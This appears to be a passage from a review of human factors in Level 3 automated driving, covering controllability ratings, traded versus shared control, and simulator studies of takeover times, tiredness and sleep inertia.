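Another approach, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), describes an activity as a network of functions and examines how ordinary variation in one spreads to the others. Researchers have used it to simulate a Level 3 handover with nine functions, including watching the traffic, understanding the situation and taking evasive action. The simulated driver was occupied with something like a book or phone when time suddenly ran short.

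One study compared three kinds of alert. The first directed the driver's attention to the traffic and the car's display, the second explained what was wrong, and the third gave an instruction. When the alert came early and the response was prompt, the network recovered with all three kinds. When the alert came late, the network could recover only if the alert made the driver look at the traffic and build an understanding from what they saw.

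The modellers concluded that drivers must stay aware of the road even while the machine is driving, which would defeat much of the purpose of Level 3. But the simulated driver who recovered had also been distracted until the alert, so the result supports at least as well the more modest conclusion that a takeover request should first direct the driver's eyes to the road. No real drivers took part, the simulation's time steps do not correspond to seconds, and the modellers used their own judgement to set how strongly conditions affected each function. The result is therefore a hypothesis about the design of alerts, which experiments with people would have to test.

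### Controllability without a driver in the loop

Carmakers have long relied on drivers to correct faults, and their safety standards take this into account. ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, describes the risk of a hazard as

R = F(f, C, S)

Here f is how often the hazardous event occurs, S is the severity of the harm, C is controllability, the ability of the people at risk to react correctly and in time, and F is the function that combines the three. If a faulty steering motor pulls the car gently to one side, a driver with both hands on the wheel feels the pull and corrects it. Engineers can therefore rate the hazard as easy to control and accept a less demanding safety requirement for the motor.

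Monkhouse and colleagues argue that the rating is based on the assumption that the driver is part of the control loop and therefore aware of the situation, which may not hold under automation. If the same motor pulls in the same way on the same road while a Level 3 user is reading, the hazard is harder to control.

*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262* gives every hazard in a fully automated car the controllability rating C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable", because nobody expects a human to intervene. At Level 3, the rating depends on the hazard, what the user is holding and how long the machine has been driving. Controllability is closely related to q in the earlier model, the chance that the human fails, but engineers often estimate it at a desk. Monkhouse and colleagues describe the usual procedure as large spreadsheets and "energetic discussions about probable driver controllability".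 If those discussions overestimate the user's ability, engineers may set too low a standard for the machine, and both the user and the machine will be weaker safeguards than the analysis suggests.

A carmaker could avoid the problem by treating every hazard during automated driving as uncontrollable. Regulation 157 comes close to this by making the machine responsible for avoiding collisions. Extending this policy to every fault and every edge of the operational design domain would produce something close to Level 4. Monkhouse and colleagues doubt that a Level 3 system with no ability to keep itself safe would be fit for production. They expect a production system to keep working long enough to hand over control or stop.

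Monkhouse and colleagues also analysed a traffic-jam feature by dividing driving into 26 groups of tasks and asking who performed each one, who monitored it and who could keep it safe. The feature affected eight groups. The machine performed and monitored the basic control tasks among them, but human and machine shared responsibility for safety. The researchers found that the standard list lacked two tasks that automation creates for the human, deciding when to use it and monitoring it. Only the first clearly applies to Level 3, because their feature required the driver to stay vigilant and SAE International's definition of Level 3 does not.

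In *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, Monkhouse (2022) developed a hazard analysis method for shared control systems and tried it on several, including automated lane keeping. She describes it as a proof of concept that still needs testing by engineers who develop cars.

### Trading control or sharing it

Many of these failures occur because control passes from one party to the other. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished trading control, in which a human and a computer do the same task at different times, from sharing control, in which they do it at the same time. Level 3 is traded control because the driver is free to let go of the wheel and watch a film while the system steers.

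De Winter and colleagues present the choice as a debate that they had staged for students over ten years. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, in which a motor applies light forces to the steering wheel, so drivers can feel where the automation is steering and follow or resist it without switching it off. Because they never stop steering, there is no handover to mistime, and they can feel when the automation goes wrong. Abbink also expects this to preserve their awareness and skill.

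In a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those using full automation left the road. De Winter objects that a complete sensor failure at the worst possible place is rare. That is a fair objection to using the result to estimate crash rates, but the experiment still shows that continuous contact with the wheel can help drivers stay in their lane when no warning comes.

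De Winter argues that sharing control brings little benefit in normal driving. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 cm from the centre of the lane when steering alone and 7.4 cm with haptic guidance. They also drove faster with the guidance, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7 km/h. Forces on the wheel can annoy drivers who want to change lanes while the automation is keeping the car in its lane, and some will switch the system off. Mode confusion also remains, because the forces may be too weak to feel when the car is already on course.

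His boldest argument uses another simulator experiment, in which drivers had to steer around a pedestrian. De Winter supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of such emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. From the experiment's results he calculates the collisions to expect in 1,000 emergencies:

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver with strong haptic guidance | 55 |
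| Driver with weak haptic guidance | 228 |

He adds that automation alone would do better even if it were right only 75% of the time. These figures concern sudden swerves, which Regulation 157 already leaves to the automation, so they support automatic collision avoidance more than handing the car back to a driver who has been reading.

Petermeijer, who looks for common ground, accuses both sides of selecting convenient evidence. He points out that a driver could keep both hands on the wheel and still be thinking about something else. Few studies have compared traded and shared control directly. In one test-track study, the same control algorithm guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle under both arrangements. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, they could correct the path but had to push against the wheel. They preferred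 shared control, at least in those conditions.

Petermeijer proposes, as a hypothesis, trading control in simple surroundings, where the system can issue takeover requests early, and sharing it where the limits of the automation are hard to predict. On this view, Level 3 would suit a congested motorway better than a city street. Abbink concedes part of this and would accept traded control once automation is reliable enough for carmakers to take responsibility while it is driving.

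Sharing control continuously would avoid the awkward handover, but the driver would lose the freedom to do something else, which is the main attraction of Level 3. Sharing control briefly during the handover might make it less awkward while preserving some of that freedom. Regulation 157 permits one form of this, steering help that fades out as the driver takes over.

### What the levels leave undesigned

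Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, blame the SAE levels for encouraging poor designs. They object mainly to "leftover allocation", which Bainbridge criticised in industrial plants. Engineers who follow this practice leave tasks to the human without asking whether they add up to a job that a person can do. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to someone whose teammate has the only instructions and may stop working at any moment without notice. The driver must then finish the work at once and take all the blame if it fails, which also raises questions of legal and moral responsibility.

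Their detailed example is a Level 2 system, so their criticism of constant supervision and of takeovers without notice applies less to Level 3. But the Level 3 user is still left with whatever the automation can't handle. The level definitions assign the fallback to a human without explaining how someone who has been reading is supposed to understand the traffic again.

One reply is that the levels are a classification and were never meant to guide design. Canellas and Haga themselves quote SAE International as saying that its scheme "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". Sheridan, who introduced levels of automation with Verplank in 1978, likewise said he never intended them as a prescription for designers.

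This is a good defence of SAE International's document, but it does not answer the complaint about how others use it. Canellas and Haga direct much of their criticism at NHTSA, which adopted the levels as its categories for automated vehicles, and Sheridan cited those categories as an example of levels unsuited to their context. If the taxonomy does not design the human's role, a regulator or carmaker has to. Regulation 157 covers part of this with its rules on warnings and driver checks, but it contains much less on how the car should help users understand the situation in the seconds between the chime and when they start to steer.

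## Simulator experiments on how long drivers need to take over

Most evidence on how long drivers take to start steering after a takeover request comes from driving simulators, where a late takeover injures nobody. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a car body or a driving seat facing screens that show a motorway. The simulated car drives itself for a few minutes while the volunteer plays a game, reads or searches for shapes on a tablet. Then the car requests a takeover, often because a crashed vehicle blocks the lane. The volunteer steers around it or brakes, then drives manually for perhaps a minute. The researchers record how the volunteer uses the controls and where the car is in its lane, and many also track the volunteer's eyes.

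Laboratories differ on when "takeover time" ends. A driver usually looks at the road first, then touches the wheel, then deliberately steers or brakes. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and counted the time up to the first conscious input. Researchers generally define this as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%, since smaller movements may only steady the car. Others measure only until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, which gives a shorter time for the same driver.

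Researchers also measure the quality of a takeover, because a fast one can still be bad. They measure how hard the driver brakes or swerves, how much the car drifts within its lane, how close it comes to the obstacle and whether the driver checks the mirrors before changing lanes.

### Five or seven seconds before a crash

*"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested how much warning drivers need to take over when they have stopped watching the road. The researchers told 32 BMW employees (average age 28) that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes of automated driving at up to 120 km/h, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed an accident in the lane. The car requested a takeover at that moment, five seconds before a collision for half the drivers and seven for the rest. Another group drove the route manually and encountered the same accident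 without any warning. The analysis covers 28 drivers from the automated group and 13 from the manual group.

Drivers given five seconds to take over began braking after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds after 3.1. They began steering slightly later, after 2.3 and 3.7 seconds respectively. A reaction time measured this way therefore depends partly on how much time the situation allows.

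Every driver reacted in time, but many handled the car roughly. Each driver's peak acceleration, from braking or swerving, averaged 6.8 m/s² in the five-second group, compared with 2.9 m/s² for manual drivers in the same situation. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8 m/s². Three drivers in the five-second group stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder when they could have changed lanes. Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. This did no harm because the middle lane was always empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that a car in the blind spot could have led to a collision in either group.

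The manual groups had only five and eight drivers, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The difference in roughness between the five-second and seven-second groups was not statistically significant. Still, the experiment shows that drivers can operate the controls well before they know enough to do so smoothly. Most of the difficulty comes after drivers have their hands on the wheel. In related work from 2014, Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler reported that drivers looked at the road within a second of the request and had their hands on the wheel within two.

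### The half-minute after the handover

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, kept measuring for a minute after the automation switched off. They analysed 37 experienced drivers travelling at about 70 mph (113 km/h) in a simulator at the University of Leeds. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

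In both drives, the drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. After about ten seconds, they steered more steadily if the automation had switched off at a regular time. Their gaze also settled sooner, whereas drivers who had lost the automation because they were looking away kept shifting their attention for much of the next minute.

The 40 seconds are based on how much the car moves from side to side. A car can wander slightly more than usual without leaving its lane, so the finding does not mean that the driver is unfit to drive during that time. But it does show that a takeover time of two or three seconds marks only the start of the driver's recovery. Under UN Regulation 157, a driver who takes the wheel and steers after four seconds could then drive for half a minute at motorway speed with less precise control than usual.

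### Handovers with time to spare

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton pointed out that researchers had concentrated on emergencies and neglected more frequent events, such as leaving the motorway at a planned exit. They asked 26 drivers to take over in ordinary traffic, with no obstacle ahead. While the car drove itself, the drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and they took significantly longer to respond after reading.

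The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. Eriksson and Stanton criticised designing handovers around the mean or median driver, because this leaves out slower drivers.

Nothing in the experiment forced drivers to hurry, so the slowest times may reflect what they chose to do rather than what they could do. A driver who takes 25 seconds on an empty road might take five if a lorry were in the way. But what drivers choose to do also matters for a Level 3 system, because the car may begin to stop itself ten seconds after the request, whether the driver is confused or still reading.

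Pampel, Large and colleagues, in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, avoided this problem by preventing drivers from taking over early. The automation in their simulator ended at a fixed time, either 5 or 50 seconds after the request. The 5-second notice represented an unplanned event such as missing lane markings, and the 50-second notice represented a known motorway exit. Sixteen people drove with both notice periods, with and without a tablet game.

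With 50 seconds' notice, drivers controlled their speed better and showed more appropriate awareness of the situation in the following minute. Both were also better when drivers had not been playing the game. Their steering, however, was worse in the first ten seconds after the drives without the game. With only 16 drivers, that odd result may not mean much. The benefit for speed control is easier to explain, because choosing a suitable speed requires understanding the traffic, while keeping a car in its lane is largely automatic for an experienced driver.

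### What many studies show together

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in a meta-analysis. The average takeover times in its 520 cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall, according to a review by Liang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times were shorter in more urgent situations and longer when drivers were holding a device. Age had no consistent effect.

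The overall average of 2.72 seconds is easy to misuse because it combines drivers who saw a crash coming with drivers who had no reason to rush, whether they were holding a tablet or nothing at all. A laboratory could get a higher or lower average by choosing different scenarios.

The effect of age on takeover time is uncertain, and two studies reviewed by Liang and colleagues had different results. In a 2018 study of non-urgent takeovers by drivers who had been reading, older drivers needed 4.3 seconds on average and younger drivers needed 3.6. A 2016 study of urgent takeovers found no significant difference between age groups. Older drivers may take more time when they have it but be as quick as younger drivers in an emergency. The two studies cannot establish this, because they also differed in other ways.

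The 2016 study found that traffic had a larger effect. Young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds to take over on an almost empty road and 3.5 seconds with at least 20 vehicles per kilometre in each lane. A phone conversation changed these times by less than half a second, probably because drivers can still look at the road while talking, but not while reading.

Liang and colleagues report in their review that takeovers generally improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. One reason is that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. The review therefore recommends adapting the time budget to the driver and the situation, which would require the car to predict how long a particular person will need.

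Such a prediction would have to cover more than the driver's knowledge of the traffic. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) separated situation awareness from spare capacity, meaning the driver's ability minus what the task demands. A driver may see everything on a crowded road and still have too little capacity left to change lanes smoothly. In their simulator, 57 people each took over nine times, with seven seconds left to avoid a collision. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task, and analysed 466 takeovers.

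Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in reflexive actions. Spare capacity had more influence on how well they then drove and how they rated the takeover. The distinction seems useful, since a warning that directs the driver's eyes to the road would improve awareness but would not make heavy traffic easier to handle. The evidence for it is weaker than the number of takeovers suggests. Some of the data came from questionnaires that drivers filled in after each takeover, and those who had just done well may have rated their ability more highly. The analysis also used a machine-learning model to find which measurements predict performance, which does not show that any of them affect it.

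Most of this research takes place on simulated motorways. *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (2026) compares a motorway with city streets, using 18 drivers who listened to music, watched videos or summarised the news. Drivers took longer to take over in the city, reported a higher workload and spread their gaze more widely. Summarising the news caused the longest delays. This suggests that a takeover time from a motorway experiment would be too short for a Level 3 system in a city, although a study this small gives little idea of the size of the difference.

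### The British study of 97 drivers

The British government commissioned an experiment to find out which activities users could safely be allowed to do during automated driving. The results appear in the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025). The research agency Lacuna ran the study with University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, using a simulator at each university. They recruited 97 people and analysed data from 87, 63 at UCL and 24 at Loughborough.

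Each person completed eight drives. They had something to do during six drives and just sat in the driver's seat during the other two. The car drove itself for two to four minutes before requesting a takeover in one of two situations. In the first, the car was travelling at 68 mph (109 km/h) and approaching signs for road works, so the driver needed to slow down. In the second, the car was moving at 37 mph (60 km/h) in congestion that then cleared, so the driver needed to speed up. No obstacle blocked the road in either situation.

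The request was a beep and a written message. The researchers did not mention the ten seconds in Regulation 157. They told participants to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so" and allowed them up to 30 seconds. At UCL, the driver took control by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel. At Loughborough, the driver had to say "Ready to drive", and a researcher then handed over control by pressing a button.

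| Activity | Mean takeover time, UCL | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Fully stopped the activity, UCL | Fully stopped the activity, Loughborough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game on a handheld phone | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 12% | 83% |
| Word search or sudoku | 4.4 s | 4.7 s | 80% | 83% |
| Magazine | 4.3 s | 4.5 s | 90% | 96% |
| Film on a phone in a cradle | 4.3 s | 4.6 s | 16% | 44% |
| Pretend popcorn (cotton balls) | 4.0 s | 4.6 s | 81% | 79% |
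| Drinking water | 3.1 s | 3.9 s | 88% | 88% |
| Nothing, road works | 3.1 s | 3.6 s | – | – |
| Nothing, congestion | 3.1 s | 3.2 s | – | – |

On average, drivers doing even the slowest activity took only one and a half to two seconds longer to take over than drivers with nothing to do. The differences between phone, puzzle and magazine are too small to support a law that allows one and bans another. Drivers in the drinking task took over quickly mainly because most of them were not holding the cup when the request came.

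The last two columns are more worrying than the times, although they need careful reading. To count as having fully stopped the phone game, a driver had to pause it and put the phone on the passenger seat. At UCL, 88% did not do both. Some dropped the phone into their lap and started driving. Others put it on the seat with the game's music still playing, then glanced at it or reached over to switch it off as they drove. People also began driving with a pen or a cup in their hand, or with a bag of "popcorn" on their lap. All of these count as quick, successful takeovers when only takeover time is measured.

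At UCL, 12% of participants fully stopped playing the phone game, compared with 83% at Loughborough. The takeover procedures may explain part of the difference. UCL participants could take over by touching a pedal, whereas those at Loughborough had to declare themselves ready, which may have prompted them to put the phone away first. The study was not designed to test this explanation, and the Loughborough group was small, but it would be easy to test properly.

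Drivers hardly used their mirrors. From the request until the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, they looked on average at the road for more than 21 seconds, at the rear-view mirror for a quarter of a second and at the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second. Five of the 87 never looked at either mirror in any of their drives. This is less alarming because neither situation called for a lane change and no other car in the simulation changed lanes. The researchers also had no recording of how often the same people check their mirrors in normal driving. Still, the lack of mirror checks is a concern because a driver who has been looking at a phone for three minutes does not know what cars are behind.

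Understanding the traffic takes much longer than grasping the wheel. The Department for Transport cites a 2017 laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter, who showed people short clips of motorway traffic and asked them to reconstruct the positions of the cars. Participants needed 7 to 20 seconds of viewing to reproduce the layout, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speeds. A driver can steer safely along an open lane without knowing the full layout, but one who must change lanes soon after taking over needs to know about the adjacent lane, and a mean takeover time of four seconds leaves little time to check it.

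### Why averages mislead

The fastest takeover in the British study took 0.7 seconds, and the slowest, by a driver who had been reading a magazine, took 24.4 seconds. Takeover times cannot fall much below a second but can be very long, so their distribution has a long right tail. The average gives little information about the slow takeovers in that tail, which determine whether ten seconds is enough.

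A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe data of this shape. Suppose that the median takeover time is 4 seconds and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.5. These are illustrative values, not measurements. The chance that a takeover lasts more than ten seconds is then

P(T > 10) = 1 − Φ(ln(10/4) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.83) ≈ 0.033

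where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. About 3% of takeovers exceed ten seconds, or some 33,000 in every million requests. The next table keeps the median at 4 seconds and changes only the spread.

| Log standard deviation | Mean takeover time | Share over 10 s | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.3 s | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 s | 3.3% | 33,000 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 s | 6.3% | 63,000 |

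From the first row to the last, the mean takeover time rises by less than half a second, but the number of late takeovers grows almost sixfold. Two systems with nearly the same mean takeover time could therefore differ greatly in how often they have to stop the vehicle themselves.

The Department for Transport does not give an overall share of takeovers that took more than ten seconds, but the published means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. For the handheld phone game, a lognormal curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts about 6% of takeovers above ten seconds at UCL (three or four people) and about 9% at Loughborough (two people). The fitted curves have medians of 3.8 and 4.4 seconds, very close to the measured 3.7 and 4.4 seconds, so the shape seems reasonable in the middle, but it is less certain that it holds in the tail.

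The data also exclude takeovers that lasted more than 30 seconds and drives in which the person never took over. This exclusion may be reasonable for comparing activities, but it removes the drivers who matter most for deciding whether a human can serve as a fallback.

More generally, small experiments can miss rare events. If 3.3% of takeovers last more than ten seconds, an experiment with 28 drivers and one takeover each has a 39% chance of recording none of them, in which case its results would show every driver taking over in time.

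Late takeovers may also be concentrated among certain drivers. At UCL, the long times tended to come from the same people, whatever they had been doing. A rate of 3% might then mean that most users are almost never late while a few are late often. The population average would understate how often those few are late, and the ten seconds would be too short for them even on an ordinary day.

Each of the 33,000 late takeovers would typically lead to a minimal risk manoeuvre, not a crash. If 100,000 cars each issued one takeover request a day, there would be about 3,300 such manoeuvres daily. Most would probably be harmless in a slow traffic jam, but at 130 km/h the safety of each would depend on following traffic reacting in time.

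### Emergencies that should not happen

Defenders of Level 3 mainly object that much of this research tests the wrong event. Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues write in *Measuring the Transition Window in Conditional Automation* that studies have largely concentrated on takeovers when a crash is imminent, although a Level 3 system is supposed to give enough notice to avoid that. In the five-second experiment of 2013, the driver had to deal with an accident that the machine is now expected to handle under Regulation 157. A system that regularly handed over in such a situation would not comply.

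The objection is sound, but it does not make Level 3 look better in every respect. Drivers react faster and more roughly when a situation is urgent, so emergency experiments overstate how sharply they would brake and swerve after a well-timed request and understate how long they would take to respond. Carmakers who dismiss the harsh braking as unrealistic therefore cannot use the two-second reaction times from the same experiments as evidence that ten seconds is generous.

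Gaspar and colleagues looked for the shortest sufficient notice in a realistic traffic-jam system. Forty drivers answered emails on a phone while the car travelled at 22 mph (35 km/h), and they were paid partly according to how many emails they dealt with. The car requested a takeover before a stopped vehicle or road works. The notice began at 7.5 seconds, then became shorter after each success and longer after each failure. A driver succeeded by starting to brake or steer at least 4.6 seconds before the car would have collided. The researchers took this limit from a separate group who had been watching the road.

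Most drivers ended up succeeding with 4 to 5 seconds' notice, but about 15% of the final values were above roughly 6.5 seconds. Drivers already looking at the road nearly always succeeded, however short the notice, while those looking down at their email succeeded only about half the time overall, and 82% of the time with 7 to 7.5 seconds' notice. Drivers who glanced up may have had an advantage besides attention, since they could sometimes have spotted the obstacle themselves.

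In this experiment, a failure meant a late response, not a collision. At 35 km/h, a car 4.6 seconds from an obstacle is about 45 metres away and can stop in 12 metres with firm braking. The results are therefore fairly encouraging for slow traffic jams with ten seconds' notice. They do not cover motorway speeds, and they suggest that any average depends on how many drivers happened to be looking up. Level 3 users have no duty to look up, and they have less reason to do so when a film is more engaging.

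### Drivers who know they are in an experiment

Participants in simulator experiments know that a takeover request is coming. In the British study, every drive ended with a request within four minutes, and participants met the same two situations repeatedly. One participant said, "As I was aware of the test situation, I maintained an awareness". Many participants who read the magazine kept glancing at the road, possibly because nobody had stressed that they did not have to watch it.

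Expecting a request should make people faster and steadier, as it did for the drivers in Leeds whose automation switched off at regular intervals. If so, ordinary users would be slower than volunteers in experiments, particularly after an hour of uneventful driving. Short laboratory drives also give people little time to grow tired or to trust the system too much, and experiments in which the request always arrives don't test what happens when the system fails without warning.

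Other features of simulator experiments may make drivers slower to take over. A late takeover has no real consequences for volunteers, so some may take less care than they would on a real motorway. The beep and written message in the British study were also a weaker prompt than the escalating warning that Regulation 157 requires, so some of the slow drivers might have responded faster in an approved car.

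The simulator itself can affect driving quality more than anything the driver was doing. Among drivers with no activity, 57% at UCL crossed a lane line or strayed by more than half a car's width after the road-works request, compared with 21% at Loughborough. In the same situation, UCL drivers took an average of 19 seconds to slow to the target speed and Loughborough drivers took less than 3, a gap far too large to attribute to differences between the drivers. Some UCL participants complained that the steering felt too light or too stiff. The researchers had no ordinary manual driving for comparison, so they could not separate poor takeovers from unfamiliar controls. Comparisons between activities within one simulator are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute number of swerves or the absolute times.

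The volunteers probably performed better than the general public would, because of how they were selected. The British study excluded people who needed glasses, because participants had to wear eye-tracking glasses. It therefore did not test drivers who read with one pair of glasses and drive with another, and who would have to find the second pair and put it on within ten seconds to see the road clearly. The study also excluded anyone with a speeding fine.

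## Experiments with tired, trusting and unwarned drivers

Someone who commutes in a Level 3 car may have slept for five hours and used the system every day for a year, and the system may eventually fail without detecting the fault. Ordinary takeover experiments leave out these conditions, but some researchers have tested drivers under them.

### How soon drowsiness sets in

In *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues tested 60 people in a motorway simulator to find out whether automation makes people sleepy sooner than driving does. Half had slept for just under five hours and came in the evening, and the other half had slept for nearly eight and came during the day. In each half, 15 people drove by hand and 15 used a Level 3 system. They had no phones and nothing to do. Every five minutes, trained raters watched each driver's face on video, counted signs such as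 yawns and slow blinks, and gave a score from 0 (alert) to 8 (extremely tired).

| Mean tiredness after | 0 min | 10 min | 20 min | 35 min | 55 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, short of sleep | 0.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 | – | – |
| Automated, rested | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Manual, short of sleep | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | – |
| Manual, rested | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

At a score of 3, a driver's eyes close for half a second to a second at a time. The researchers triggered the takeover as soon as a sleep-deprived driver reached that score, so the dashes mark when half the group had finished. Rested people using the automation became more tired than people who drove by hand after a bad night. Several drivers in the automated groups fell asleep or closed their eyes for long periods.

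The raters could probably tell from the video who was steering, and their scale counted a firm grip on the wheel as a sign of alertness, which may have exaggerated the difference. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using electrodes to record the slow, rolling eye movements that come as a person drifts towards sleep. Across three simulator studies, 59 people each drove by hand for about 48 minutes and supervised an automated car for the same time. Participants in the first study averaged 14.5 of these eye movements while supervising and 5.0 while driving. In the second study, the averages were 6.9 and 0.8. The participants had slept their usual amount, about six hours a night.

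Tired drivers still took over fairly well. In the Braunschweig experiment of Vogelpohl and colleagues, the takeover request came when heavy rain began, and five seconds later the car ahead braked from 120 to 80 km/h. Tired drivers switched the automation off after 3.2 seconds on average, and rested drivers after 2.4. *Tiredness and level 3*, a fuller account published in 2017 by the German insurers' accident research body (UDV), reports that the tired drivers coped with the braking car about as well as the manual drivers did.

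UDV nevertheless recommends 12 to 15 seconds' warning, because most drivers took that long to glance at both the mirror and the speedometer. This delay is weak evidence of poor awareness, since even those who had been driving all along took 10.4 seconds on average to first look at the speedometer, perhaps because they already knew their speed. The drivers using automation took 12.2 seconds.

UDV also advises that a Level 3 drive should last no more than 15 minutes if the user has nothing else to do, which would seldom be true of a user with a phone. Wörle and Metz, in *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, cite two studies in which non-driving tasks held off drowsiness, and they describe the evidence on whether tiredness harms takeovers as mixed. UDV even suggests that the car might supply a distraction to keep the user awake. The defenders of Level 3 have the stronger argument on this point,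 although the choice of activity probably matters. When Flynn-Evans and colleagues let people play their own music in the third study, lapses of attention measured after the drive no longer differed between supervising and driving, but supervising still produced far more slow eye movements (5.8 against 0.8).

### Waking up to a takeover request

Level 3 does not permit sleep, but Wörle and Metz found that some drivers sleep anyway. In their simulator, 30 people used a Level 3 system on six drives of 30 to 90 minutes. The instructions quoted German law, which lets drivers turn away from the traffic but requires them to stay alert enough to take over. Two of the drives were deliberately dull, and one of those began at six in the morning, after participants had slept for at most four hours. Brain recordings showed that 14 of the 30 slept at least once.

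After the first drive, 17 participants said they would sleep at least occasionally in a real Level 3 car, and 11 of those knew that the system did not allow it. They trusted the system more than the others did and looked at the road less. In later interviews with 22 of the participants, only seven still said they would sleep, some of them only on a familiar route or once they had learned to trust the car. Sleeping in a simulator is not dangerous, so these figures may overstate how many people would sleep on a motorway.

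A person who wakes suddenly goes through sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and slow thinking that can last up to half an hour. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) measured its effect on 31 drivers. Each driver took over once while alert and once after brain recordings had confirmed stable sleep. Fifteen seconds after waking, they made more driving errors than when alert. Their lane keeping was very poor for the first three minutes, and their speed was less steady for at least ten.

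Fifteen seconds is already 50% longer than the minimum under UN Regulation 157. *Resync* (2021) summarises another study by Wörle's group, which found that 60 seconds should be enough after sleep, although reactions were still about three seconds slower. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) let nine people wake up in their own time over 33 simulated drives. The participants took a minute and a half on average to switch off the automation, and the slowest took about three and a half minutes. That experiment concerned Level 4, where people might ordinarily nap in the car.

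Limiting the length of naps does not reliably prevent driving errors after waking. Airlines limit pilots' naps to 40 minutes to prevent deep sleep. *Strategic naps in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by waking 24 people after 20, 40 or 60 minutes. They made more driving errors after deeper sleep, but not after longer naps. People who had slept very little the night before could fall into deep sleep too quickly for a time limit to prevent it.

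A second analysis of the same drives, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), reports that drivers who woke from stable or deep sleep still showed the slow brain waves typical of sleep, although their hearts beat faster than after a takeover from wakefulness. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that the stress of having to act at once raised the heart rate. A loud alarm may therefore startle a sleeping driver into moving without making the person fit to drive.

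In one experiment, however, sleeping drivers made errors in a smaller share of takeovers than drivers who were awake. When heavy rain ended the automation in Wörle and Metz's early-morning drive, 13 of the 28 takeover requests came while the driver was asleep. Raters found errors in 5 of those 13 takeovers, compared with 11 of the 15 by drivers who were awake. This doesn't show that sleep did no harm, because the count includes the lightest stage of sleep and the people who slept were not a random selection. Those who wake easily may be more willing to doze; one participant was a paramedic used to napping on call. At the motorway exit later in the same drive, nearly everyone made errors, whether or not they had been asleep.

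### Five days with the same system

Most simulator studies test each driver only once. Large, Burnett and colleagues, in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, had 49 people make the same 30-minute commute on five consecutive days in a simulator at the University of Nottingham. The car drove itself for about 20 minutes on a dual carriageway. Participants could bring things to do, and most brought a phone. On ordinary days they got a warning to prepare 60 seconds before the handover and an instruction to resume control ten seconds before it. On the fourth day bad weather ended the automation early, and they got only ten seconds' notice, with an urgent alarm.

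*How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019) reports that participants spent about a third of the automated drive looking at the road on Monday and less than a fifth by Friday. Their trust in the system began at 5.4 on a seven-point scale and rose over the week, and the emergency did not lower it. They also grew more casual about the 60-second notice, using it to put their things away at leisure instead of getting ready to drive.

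Their steering, meanwhile, improved. On the first day, the average driver drifted more than two metres to the left within three seconds of taking over and had not returned to the lane after ten. On the second and third days, drivers took about eight seconds to return. On the last two days they stayed in their lane throughout, though some way off centre. They steered most steadily on the fourth day, after the emergency. Large and colleagues attributed this to the alarm having woken them up.

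Some of this improvement may have come from drivers getting used to the simulator, an Audi fitted with a gaming steering wheel. No comparison group drove manually all week, so the experiment cannot separate practice at takeovers from practice with the wheel. Even so, the two-metre drift disappeared within four days, which suggests that single-visit experiments make handovers look worse than they would be for a regular user.

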